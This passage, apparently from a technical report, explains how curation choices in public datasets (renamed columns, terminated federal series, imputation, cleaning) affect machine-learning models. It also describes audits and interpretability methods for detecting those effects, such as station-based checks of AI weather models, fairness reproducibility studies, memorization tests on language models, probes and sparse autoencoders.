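Freilich and Kesselheim compared words, not numbers, so it is unclear whether any of the values changed too. They could study only datasets with an archived copy, which may not be typical. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the description more consistent, because the agency had previously used both words for the same data. Some of the edits may have been improvements, but without a log, a user would have to ask the agency which ones were.

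A wrong column name can affect a model even if every value stays the same. Suppose one survey records people's gender in a column named "gender," and another records their sex at birth in a column named "sex." A developer who combines the files by column name gets two separate columns, but if an agency has renamed the first column "sex," the two are merged. If 1 percent of people would answer the two questions differently, the mistake would hardly affect the model's overall test score. But that 1 percent would include many of the transgender patients whose care a researcher might want to study.

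An outage is easier to notice than a renamed column, because downloads still work after a column is renamed. In February 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took its public data portal offline and later restored it, as Fortune (2025) reported. A program that tried to download data during the outage would have failed, and its owner would have known.

Developers can detect changes to a data file by keeping a dated copy and its checksum, although a different checksum doesn't show why the file changed. They should do the same for the catalog entry and the codebook, because an agency can change a description without changing the data file.

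### Series and columns that end

Agencies also stop collecting data. News reports have often said that the US government removed about 3,000 datasets in early 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?*, by Denice Ross and Chris Dick, traces the figure to the counter on Data.gov, the federal data catalog, and calls it a poor measure. Former White House statistician Chris Marcum gave one reason in an interview with the Library Innovation Lab (2026). When an agency grouped five datasets into a collection, the counter dropped by four, although no data had disappeared. The updated site counts each dataset separately.

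Ross and Dick counted 28 data products that had ended as of July 2026. They counted a survey with many files as one product and required evidence such as an agency notice. Other counts are broader. According to the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*, Marcum (2026) estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 datasets had been removed from public access, some of which volunteers had copied.

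Many more datasets continue but have lost columns. Newsjunkie's *Disaggregating federal dataset terminations from data-element removals* (2026) analyzes a later version of the tracker that Ross and Dick describe. It lists 38 terminated datasets and 337 removals of particular items, 74 percent of which involved questions about gender. Twenty-two of the terminated datasets were recurring series whose earlier data remained available.

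When a series ends, developers keep using its last file as it ages. The Department of Agriculture, for example, ended the Current Population Survey's food security supplement, which it called redundant. Developers can still use the old files to train a model that predicts which households can't afford enough food, but they will have no new answers from the supplement to test it against.

Removing a column can also make a problem harder to measure. In March 2025, the government removed race and ethnicity from the public portal on its workforce. A developer could still use newer files to predict which employees will resign, but couldn't use them to check whether the predictions are less accurate for Black employees.

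The Household Pulse Survey's gender identity fields disappeared for a time and were back in the historical data by May 2026, though the survey no longer includes them. Two researchers who cite the same year of the survey may therefore have downloaded different columns. A version number would make the difference clear.

Ross and Dick point out that every administration ends some collections, often for good reasons. The Bureau of Economic Analysis explained why it stopped publishing income and output for metropolitan areas, kept the county figures, and gave users a tool to add them up. Ross and Dick don't count that change in their tracker.

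### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on data for high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*). Article 10, as amended in 2026, requires developers to have suitable practices for managing training and test data (European Commission, *Article 10*). These practices cover where the data came from, preparation such as labeling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent." Developers must also look for biases and relevant gaps.

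The article covers label conventions fairly directly. It doesn't mention imputation or exclusion criteria by name, but the preparation steps it lists are only examples, so the article probably covers both. Under the article, data should also be as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. A developer can make a table complete by filling every gap or by deleting every row that has one. Either choice can bias a model, so the table should come with a record of which was made.

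Annex IV of the Act sets out the technical documentation for these systems. According to VDE, a German engineering association, this includes each dataset's origin, labeling and cleaning procedures, and versions. Regulators can use the documentation, but developers don't have to publish all of it, so it may not help others who use the same data.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 8, 2026, postponed these duties. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for uses such as exam scoring and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

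The delay is partly due to late technical standards. European standards bodies were due to finish them in April 2025, but by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has postponed the problem without fixing it.

EU rules already require developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, this requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance since August 2, 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Commission won't audit the content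 itself.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline." One of the summary's main purposes is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it focuses on where the content came from. A developer could list the American Community Survey as a source without mentioning that the Census Bureau had imputed some of the earnings.

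Both sets of duties apply to AI developers. They don't require a statistics office to add flags to a survey file just because a company might train a model on it, and the company can't document edits that the office never disclosed.

### What US law requires

US open-data rules require each federal agency to keep an inventory of its datasets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026). Each entry must name and define the dataset's variables and give the date of the last update. Guidance from January 2025 sets out how agencies should do this, and Data.gov combines the inventories into a public catalog.

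An update date shows that something changed, but the law doesn't require agencies to keep earlier versions available. It also doesn't say whether or how they may remove a dataset from the catalog. A separate provision requires "adequate notice" when an agency substantially changes or ends a significant information product. Agencies generally have to ask for public comment when they change a survey or form, but Ross and Dick note that they usually don't have to when they end one. Data from satellites and other sensors typically have no such notice requirement.

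Stricter rules apply when an agency transfers permanent electronic records to the National Archives. The agency must include a codebook whose definitions and codes match the data. But only about 2 to 5 percent of federal records are permanent, and the transfer may happen long after developers have started using a file.

### What good records cost

Marcum told the Library Innovation Lab that completing the federal inventories would "take an army." Data.gov lists more than 500,000 datasets, which he thinks is about a tenth of what agencies have. Some of the rest may still be on paper. It is also unclear whether agencies should list every smaller dataset their staff derive from a larger one, although a developer may end up using the derived file instead of the original. The Data Rescue Project warns that staff cuts leave less time to describe data.

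Recording a choice takes much less work when the choice is made than years later. A program that copies a donor's earnings into a record can mark the value as copied in the next column, and one that deletes duplicates can record how many it deleted. Ding and colleagues had to reconstruct the origins of the Adult dataset column by column.

Privacy limits how much an agency can reveal. Suppose version 1.0 of a survey has 19,000 rows, version 1.1 has 18,999, and the office notes in its log that it removed one woman at her request. Anyone with both files can find her answers. Totals can also reveal hidden values. If a metropolitan area has 100 employees in some industry and two of its three counties have 60 and 30, the third must have 10. The Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped publishing its metropolitan figures partly because they forced it to hide more county figures.

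Offices can reduce these risks by rounding small counts and making several corrections at once. They can also describe a privacy rule without marking the rows it affected. A flag on every value with added noise would point to the people the noise is meant to hide, such as the mother of sextuplets. Flags for ordinary imputation are usually safer, since they show only that someone skipped a question.

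Users can also overlook good records, as with the misreported version of ERA5's forecast model and the allocation flags that Folktables' income task does not use. Papers on algorithmic fairness often omit how the data was prepared.

Publishers can make records harder to miss by putting them where people load the data. A package could include the flag columns by default, so that a developer has to remove them on purpose. Fairlearn's warning on its copy of Boston Housing similarly reaches people who would never look up the documentation, though only if they get the data from Fairlearn.

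## Testing a trained model against other data and other choices

Flags and change logs show what a publisher did to a dataset, but not how much this affected a particular model, and many files come without them. A developer can measure the effect directly with four kinds of test, called *audits*.

| Audit | What goes in | What comes out | Curation choices it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements | Predictions, plus measurements from outside the dataset | Error against the measurements, next to error against the dataset | Biased imputation, capped or averaged labels |
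| Split scores | Held-out records with a flag, date or source | A separate score for each group of records | Imputation, rules that changed over time, differences between laboratories |
| Retraining | The training program and several versions of the dataset | A set of predictions from each version | Exclusion criteria, thresholds, cleaning methods |
| Planted changes | Records and an added error of known size | How far the predictions move | Any rule the developer can imitate |

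### Weather forecasts against Indian weather stations

Researchers usually score AI weather models against ERA5, the same reanalysis the models learned from. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, instead checked seven of these models against measurements from India, focusing on the monsoon. The models included GraphCast, GenCast, Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS. For temperature and wind near the ground in 2022, average errors were 15 to 45 percent larger when measured against 458 weather stations than against ERA5. For forecasts 15 days ahead, the errors differed by a factor of about two.

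Most of the models agreed best with ERA5. Aurora, which Microsoft trained on a mixture of 16 datasets, agreed best with ECMWF's HRES forecasts. So did GraphCast's longer forecasts, most likely because its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES data. The models tended to look most accurate when the reference data resembled their training data.

Only part of the extra error comes from ERA5, because a station's readings can differ from the average for its grid cell. To find out how much of a model's error was already in the training data, an auditor can score ERA5 against the same stations and use

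$$\text{model} - \text{station} = (\text{model} - \text{ERA5}) + (\text{ERA5} - \text{station}).$$

Suppose the average temperature is 31°C at a station, 29.5°C in ERA5 and 29.3°C in the model's forecasts. The forecasts are 1.7°C colder than the station, and 1.5°C of that difference was already in ERA5. But the station may be in a warm spot, so the auditor needs many stations, or a correction for altitude, before attributing the 1.5°C to an error in ERA5.

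Three of the models also forecast rain. In 2024 they predicted more light rain and less moderate and heavy rain than India's rain gauges recorded, but closely matched the distribution of rainfall in ERA5, as would be expected if they had learned ERA5's rainfall.

All three models predicted slightly more rain in total than the gauges recorded. Gupta and colleagues think the gauges are the most likely cause, because wind and splashing can make a gauge read too low and some areas have too few gauges. The satellite they used to check cloud forecasts infers cloud cover from properties such as the pressure at the cloud tops, rather than measuring it directly. Independent data are still useful because their errors differ from those in the training data, even if they aren't smaller. If a model disagrees in the same way with two unrelated instruments, neither instrument is likely to be the cause.

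### When the reference is another reanalysis

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI climate models. The project's rules require developers to train on ERA5 alone, and the organizers also score every model against ERA5. They acknowledge that ERA5 is a poor reference for rainfall and some climate trends. The design works well for comparing ways of building a model, because every model has the same training data and target, but a model can improve its score by copying ERA5's errors.

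Repeating an evaluation with a second reference dataset can show whether the results depend on the first. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, scored HRES and three AI models on extreme weather in 2020. They used ERA5 as the reference, then repeated part of the comparison with ECMWF's operational analysis. The results were broadly consistent, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on which of the two they used. However, both references come from versions of the same physical model, so neither comparison would reveal an error they share.

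The AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, did better than HRES in most of these tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking weather. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Before scoring, Biegert and colleagues turned each forecast into probabilities, based on what had happened when the same model made similar forecasts. If a model's forecasts of 38°C usually come before days of 41°C, this method gives a high probability to temperatures near 41°C when the model forecasts 38°C.

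The score therefore measures how much useful information a forecast contains after any consistent bias is removed. This suits a forecaster who can make the same correction, but it is not enough on its own for an audit of curation choices, because it could hide a cold bias or a soft cap inherited from the training data. Biegert and colleagues describe related work in which AI models forecast record-breaking events less often than HRES did, so they typically erred by missing records, while HRES more often raised false alarms.

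### Scores split by flag, period or source

An overall score can hide a problem that affects only some records. Examining groups of records separately exposed match bias in imputed earnings, the pneumothorax detector's reliance on chest drains and, in He and colleagues' hourly energy check, the jumps in ERA5. The auditor needs a test file that includes the flag or date used to separate the records, even if the model doesn't take it as an input.

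Henn and colleagues scored the models separately on the training period, 1979 to 2014, and the test period, 2015 to 2024. Most models were too cold in the test period. Some reproduced its faster warming fairly well, while others, including a newer version of ACE2, underestimated it. DLESyM's training data ran to June 2016, so it included the first year and a half of the test period.

The organizers also barred developers from using carbon dioxide levels as an input. Carbon dioxide rises steadily, so a model can infer the date from it and memorize when particular events, such as a strong El Niño, happened. A model that did this would do well in the training period for the wrong reason.

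A difference between two groups of records doesn't prove that curation caused it, because the groups may differ in other ways. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 398 public census tables with missing values in more than 1,100 columns. For 91 percent of those columns, they could use the other columns to predict which values were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. A high F1 score is easier to reach when most values are missing. If 90 percent of a column is blank, a program that always predicts "missing" scores about 0.95. Even so, the result suggests that people with missing answers often differ systematically from everyone else.

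An auditor should compare otherwise similar groups, for example by comparing reported and imputed earnings among workers of the same age and occupation. Choosing a few splits in advance also helps, because with 20 unrelated splits and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, about one will look significant by chance.

### Retraining on other versions of the data

To see how an exclusion criterion or a threshold affects a model, a developer can prepare several defensible versions of the dataset, train the same kind of model on each, and test the models on the same records. The developer should repeat each training run with different random starting values, as Sun and colleagues did when they removed the strongest cyclones. If predictions for a patient vary by 1 point between repeat runs but by 6 points between versions of the data, the choice of version matters.

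Outsiders can rarely redo an agency's curation, because the raw answers are confidential, but they can study how researchers prepare the public files for their own experiments. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, did this for 280 uses of 36 datasets in 142 publications on algorithmic fairness. Many of the researchers' choices, such as dropping groups or merging categories, are ones that publishers also make.

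One of the datasets was COMPAS, named after software that US courts use to assess the risk posed by defendants. The news organization ProPublica compiled the dataset from records in Broward County, Florida, and it divides people into six racial groups. Of the 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough detail for Simson and colleagues to tell how the researchers had handled race.

| Treatment of race in COMPAS | Publications |
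|---|---|
| Dropped the people in some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six groups | 1 |

Of the 59 publications, 53 ended up with only two groups. Only the publication that kept everybody had Asian and Native American people as separate groups, so the other experiments couldn't have shown how a model treats them. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers reduce the data to two groups partly because many fairness methods are easier to use and compare that way.

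They then used the Bank dataset to measure how much preparation can change a result. The dataset describes phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits, and the task is to predict which customers signed up. Across nine publications, researchers had prepared it in seven different ways. They used two versions of the file and tested fairness by age, job or marital status. Those who used age also split the two groups at different ages.

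Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and averaged the results over ten random splits. They ranked the models twice, once by F1, their measure of accuracy, and once by *equalized odds*, which compares how often a model correctly or wrongly predicts "yes" for each group. They used a rank correlation to check whether the rankings agreed across versions. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

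The average correlation between versions was 0.747 for accuracy and 0.04 for fairness. A developer could therefore expect a model that was accurate on one version to be reasonably accurate on another, but the fairest model on one version might be among the least fair on the next. In one comparison, the second-fairest model became the second-least fair. Rankings of methods designed to improve fairness were also unstable.

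Some of this instability is unsurprising. A model that treats age groups equally won't necessarily treat married and single people equally, and several of the seven versions measure fairness between different groups. The models' fairness scores were also closer together than their accuracy scores, with an average range of 0.10 compared with 0.20, and small random differences can reorder models that are nearly tied. The instability is still a problem for anyone who reads that a method is "fairest on Bank," because the dataset's name doesn't specify which version the researchers used.

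In half of the 262 prediction experiments, readers had to guess which input columns the researchers had used, or could not tell at all. For the German Credit dataset, 10 of 22 publications reported extracting people's sex from a column that doesn't contain that information.

Simson and colleagues' main sample ends in 2021. They also checked papers from 2023 and found much the same practices, except that researchers had quickly adopted Folktables. Newer projects try to make data preparation easier to compare. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces a framework for testing methods that make training data fairer, and warns that small changes in preparation can alter results significantly. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) introduces FairGround, a collection of datasets meant to make fairness research more reproducible.

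### Different cleaning for training and testing

Companies often change how they clean incoming data without retraining the model that uses it. To test the effects of this, Nevin, Lees and Groth trained about 6,000 models to predict either people's ages from census data or the prices of Airbnb rentals (*The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, 2025). They cleaned the training and test data separately, then tried every combination of the two.

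Nevin and colleagues had 98 cleaning procedures for the Airbnb data. With a random forest, a common type of model, the best training data for a given test set came from a different procedure than the test set's own in 93 of the 98 cases. If all 98 procedures were equally good, the matching one would be best only about once in 98 tries, so this result is not strong evidence for mismatched cleaning. The differences in score were statistically significant in 87 cases, but the researchers picked the best procedure after seeing the scores, which makes it look better than it is.

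In all 98 cases, the best training data came from one of only six cleaning procedures, which suggests that some ways of cleaning produce a better model whatever is later done to the test data. The effect was weaker for the other two types of model, and not significant for one of them.

Cleaning the test data often mattered more than cleaning the training data. When all three model types were trained on the same version of the Airbnb data, gradient boosting was the worst on every test set. But it scored higher on some test sets with incomplete records removed than the other two did on test sets with missing values filled in, so someone comparing scores across differently cleaned test sets could have chosen it by mistake.

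A model may score higher only because the test became easier. Some of the procedures replaced unusual values with an average, including unusual prices, which the models had to predict. Replacing a $2,000 rental's price with $150 can make the price easier to predict, but it doesn't bring the prediction closer to what a guest would pay. Keeping one carefully checked test set and changing only the training data is therefore safer for an audit.

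Nevin and colleagues also found that people from racial minorities were more likely to have missing values in the census data, so a change in how a company fills those gaps would affect their records more often.

### Planted errors

If a developer adds an error of known size to the training data, any change in the model beyond its normal variation must come from that error. Zhu and colleagues wrote SAVAGE, software that searches for the most damaging errors. It tries combinations of conditions that an error might depend on, such as a person's age and type of work, keeps those that hurt the model most, and then adjusts their ranges. In most of the experiments, it altered the training data but not the test data.

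The table gives results for logistic regression after various automatic cleaning methods were used to try to repair the damage. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Planted error | Share of rows affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values in one column | Less than 10% | AUC fell by more than 0.05 for most methods |
| Missing values | 30% | AUC fell by more than 0.15 in most cases |
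| Wrong labels or selectively removed records, Adult | 15% | AUC below 0.6 for every method |
| Wrong labels or selectively removed records, employee resignations | 25% | AUC below 0.45 for every method |

Methods designed for bad data didn't always help. On the Adult dataset, wrong labels in 10 percent of rows lowered an ordinary model's F1 score from 0.555 to 0.32. A fairness method designed to cope with wrong labels made predictions more equal between groups, but its F1 score was 0.20.

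These are worst cases, because the software searched for the most harmful pattern it could find. Ordinary curation will usually do less harm. To estimate the effect of a specific rule, a developer can deliberately add more of the kind of error that rule introduces.

Suppose, for example, that the released file gives a union wage gap of 0.14 and that, according to its documentation, 30 percent of earnings are imputed. The developer randomly selects reported earnings for another 10 percent of the file and replaces them with donors' earnings, following the Census Bureau's matching rule. The gap falls to 0.12, and replacing 10 percent more lowers it to 0.10. If every 10 points of imputation lower the gap by 0.02, the original 30 points lowered it by 0.06, and the true gap was about 0.20. This works only if the developer imitates the matching rule correctly and if people who skipped the question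 resemble those who answered.

Planted errors can also test the other audits. If a developer plants an error that shifts one group's earnings by 5 percent and an audit that splits results by group misses it, a clean result from the same audit on the real data is weak evidence that they contain no similar error.

### Public tables that language models have memorized

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which includes copies of popular datasets. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for whether a model has memorized a table:

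- In the header test, the model gets the first few rows of the file and has to continue it word for word.
- In the row completion test, it gets several consecutive rows from a random place and has to produce the next one.
- In the feature completion test, it gets a row with one nearly unique value missing, such as a name, and has to supply that value.
- In the first token test, it has to produce only the beginning of the next row.

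GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six older public datasets. GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris, a small table of flower measurements. It could also reproduce the opening rows of Adult, which appear in many tutorials, but not rows from random positions. *CoRTeC* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reproduced rows 2 to 25 of Adult exactly, including each person's survey weight, but none of 25 rows from random positions.

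Bordt and colleagues tested whether memorization raised scores by changing a few digits that didn't matter for the prediction. GPT-4's accuracy in predicting which Titanic passengers survived dropped from 96 to 82 percent. Similar changes made no significant difference on tables that became available only after the models' training data ended. On Adult, GPT-4 scored 81 percent both before and after the change, which is consistent with it having memorized only the beginning of the file.

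Splitting by date gave an even clearer result. GPT-4's typical error in predicting the next day's NASDAQ stock index was 0.07 percent for 2020, within the period its training data covered, and 1.30 percent for 2022, outside that period. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20 percent in 2022.

A model can learn a table's contents without being able to reproduce them word for word. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked models to choose the true values from five options. They also tested altered tables, such as ones with column names replaced by codes. Word-for-word tests had found no sign of the Adult dataset in the models tested, but all six models in their main results beat random guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers found signs of earlier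 exposure for four of eight public datasets, more often in larger models.

Beating random guessing is weak evidence that a model has seen a dataset, since the model can rule out some options using general knowledge, such as the fact that husbands are usually men. The altered tables help separate this general knowledge from knowledge of the dataset. Silvestri and colleagues also stress that a negative result doesn't prove that a model has never seen a table.

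Memorization undermines all four audits. Split scores are hard to interpret if the model has already seen the held-out records. Retraining is less informative because removing records before fine-tuning doesn't remove what the model learned from them earlier, so the exclusion may look harmless. If the developer plants an error, the model may partly fall back on the original value. Outside measurements don't help if they were also in the training text.

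The safest test data are records published after the model's training ended, or records that were never openly available. Bordt and colleagues found no sign of memorization for a credit dataset that people had to register to download.

### The number of combinations

Nevin and colleagues combined seven ways to treat missing values, seven to treat outliers and two to treat duplicates, which gave them 98 cleaning procedures ($7 \times 7 \times 2$). A fourth data problem with five possible treatments would have raised the total to 490. Their small models took about 591 hours of computing time. If each model took a week to train, as in the cyclone experiment, training on 98 versions one after another would take almost two years.

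A developer can reduce the number of training runs by testing one choice at a time. Ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 combinations, but testing each change separately takes only 11 runs, including one on the original data. This method misses effects that depend on two choices together. For example, the method for filling gaps makes no difference if an earlier step deletes every incomplete record. Training on a random sample of the combinations would catch some of these effects, and Nevin and colleagues suggest picking a small set of cleaning procedures that produce a wide range of results.

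Developers can also save time by searching for harmful choices with a fast model and then testing only the worst ones on the slow model. Zhu and colleagues did this with planted errors and made the search more than ten times faster on datasets with millions of rows. The fast model should resemble the slow one. In their tests, the cleaning methods ranked in much the same order for decision trees as for random forests, which are built from many such trees, but a developer can't assume that the order would be similar for a neural network.

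## Looking inside the model for traces of the dataset

The audits in the previous section compare a model's predictions under different conditions. Someone with access to the model itself can also examine its *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes between input and prediction. If the activations differ systematically between imputed and reported values, between two hospitals, or between weather records from before and after a change in processing, they contain a trace of how people made the dataset. Some methods for finding such traces can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

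### Maps of what a prediction relied on

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied models that recognize objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photos. Their method starts with the model's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In the basic version, if neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its share of the relevance $R$ is

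$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j.$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and got two-thirds of its input from one neuron and a third from another, it passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The pixels' relevance scores add up to the model's output, and drawing them over the photo gives a *relevance map*.

For some horse photos, one classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag gave the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had one. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened a lot, and when they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse." A neural network that was also accurate on the test set relied on the horse and rider instead.

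Thousands of maps are too many to inspect one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues used software to group similar ones. The horse maps fell into four groups. One showed horses and riders, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the source tag, in portrait and landscape photos. The grouping also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when checking its maps by hand. They had padded the edges of the photos to make them square, as the network required, and it had learned to recognize airplanes partly by the plain blue padding.

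Medical images gave similar results. If a dataset's COVID-positive X-rays come from one hospital and its negative ones from another, any hospital-specific mark predicts the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that COVID detectors relied on such confounding factors rather than on signs of disease. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists side markers, annotations and image borders among these factors. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. A side marker, for example, can look much the same in two hospitals.

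A map can suggest that a model relies on shortcuts without confirming it. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps highlighted the lower lungs, where the disease is often visible, but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which the paper calls only a possible sign of shortcuts. Cutting out the wires and running the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, would show more firmly whether the model relies on them.

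### Reading the hospital from a tissue image

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The usual kind multiplies the activations $h$ by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{hospital A} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The model stays fixed, and only $w$ and $b$ are trained. If the probe does well on new images, the activations contain information about the hospital in an easily readable form.

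de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, did this for ten models that turn microscope images of tissue into activations for other programs to use. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which has nothing to do with the patient's disease. The test set had 2,000 image patches, with five cancer types and five medical centers. From the activations of a model called Phikon-v2, a probe identified the center with 99.3 percent accuracy and the cancer type with only 83 percent.

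For each image, they also took the 50 images with the most similar activations and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same center. If 30 neighbors share the cancer type and 40 share the center, this *robustness index* is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2.

De Jong and colleagues tested whether the center affected diagnoses by examining the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its neighbors. When it was wrong about breast or colon cancer, they checked where the misleading neighbors came from. With Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest ones came from the same center as the misclassified image, compared with a fifth expected by chance.

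Site information in the activations does the most harm when the centers' patients differ. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that it can make classifiers worse when the training data are imbalanced, for example if one center supplies most of the cases of a rare cancer. Some models are consistently better than others. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 of them on three benchmarks, and the rankings were nearly the same each time.

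### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what its labels describe. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites a layer's activations $v$ as a sum of a few patterns, called *features*, chosen from a large dictionary:

$$v \approx b + \sum_j \alpha_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is a feature, $\alpha_j$ is how strongly it is active, and nearly all the $\alpha_j$ are zero for any one input. Researchers then look at when each feature is active. This often works better than looking at single neurons, because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things.

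Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used autoencoders to analyze ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched biological concepts recorded in Swiss-Prot, compared with at most 46 neurons. When they shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the analysis, no features matched those concepts, though hundreds still matched individual amino acids. Some of what an autoencoder finds therefore comes from the input data rather than from the model's training.

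Some apparent mistakes turned out to be missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One feature, which is active at a particular position in a pattern called the Nudix box, was strongly active in a protein with no Nudix label. Data from InterPro, another database, confirmed that the protein has the pattern. A second feature helped identify a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes. ESM-2 could help reveal these gaps because it had learned from sequences rather than from Swiss-Prot's labels. A model trained to reproduce those labels might have learned the omissions too.

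Researchers looking inside weather models have mostly searched for weather phenomena. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, split the 512 activations at each point of a middle layer of GraphCast into 4,096 features, of which at most 32 are active at once. One feature tracked tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. Another tracked the extent of Arctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. Others matched the mesh of points on which GraphCast does its calculations, and so reflect the model's design rather than its data.

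They then changed the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida. Strengthening or weakening the feature did the same to the predicted hurricane. The storms mostly kept a realistic path and balance of forces, but increasing the feature by 50 percent produced a runaway storm. GraphCast therefore uses this feature, or something closely tied to it, to predict a storm's strength.

Researchers could use the same tools to look for traces of how ERA5 was produced. ECMWF reran the years 2000 to 2006 to correct the cold bias in the stratosphere, so there are two versions of the data for the same days. A researcher could run GraphCast on both and compare the activations and forecasts, knowing that the weather was identical. Comparing records from before and after 2006 would be less informative, because the climate and the observations also changed.

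Researchers should retrain the autoencoder before naming a promising feature, because a second run may not produce the same one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast. All five spread information about cyclones over several features, but the features differed between autoencoders, and the F1 score of the best one for locating cyclones ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found even less agreement between runs in models where one direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. Setting that direction aside before training raised the share of matching features from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5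 percent.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) combined an autoencoder with a probe to look for traces of a scanner in *EXPOSE*. They used 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each scanned in two ways, so the images in a pair differed only in how they were made. They used the probe to find the features that best identified the second scanner, then set those features to zero and trained a new classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

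| Input to the relapse classifier | AUC, the two scanners | AUC, four other kinds of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 autoencoder features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 scanner features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 scanner features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are small, and most of the improvement on the two original scanners came from the autoencoder rather than from removing anything. Witte and colleagues also trained a new classifier each time, so the table shows how well a classifier can do without the scanner features, not how much the old classifier relied on them.

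### From a prediction back to the training records

*Data attribution* estimates how much each training record contributed to a prediction. The direct method is to remove a record and retrain the model, but this is too slow to repeat for a million records. *Influence functions* use the trained model to estimate the effect of removing a record, without retraining.

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and $L_j$ for the penalty on training record $j$. Training ends where the average penalty is lowest, so its slope there is zero. Giving record $j$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ adds a slope of $\epsilon \nabla L_j$, and $\theta$ shifts until the total is zero again. How far it shifts depends on how sharply the average penalty curves, which a matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes:

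$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_j, \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_j.$$

The second expression is the influence of training record $j$ on the penalty for a test record. If it is positive, record $j$ makes the model's prediction for that test record worse.

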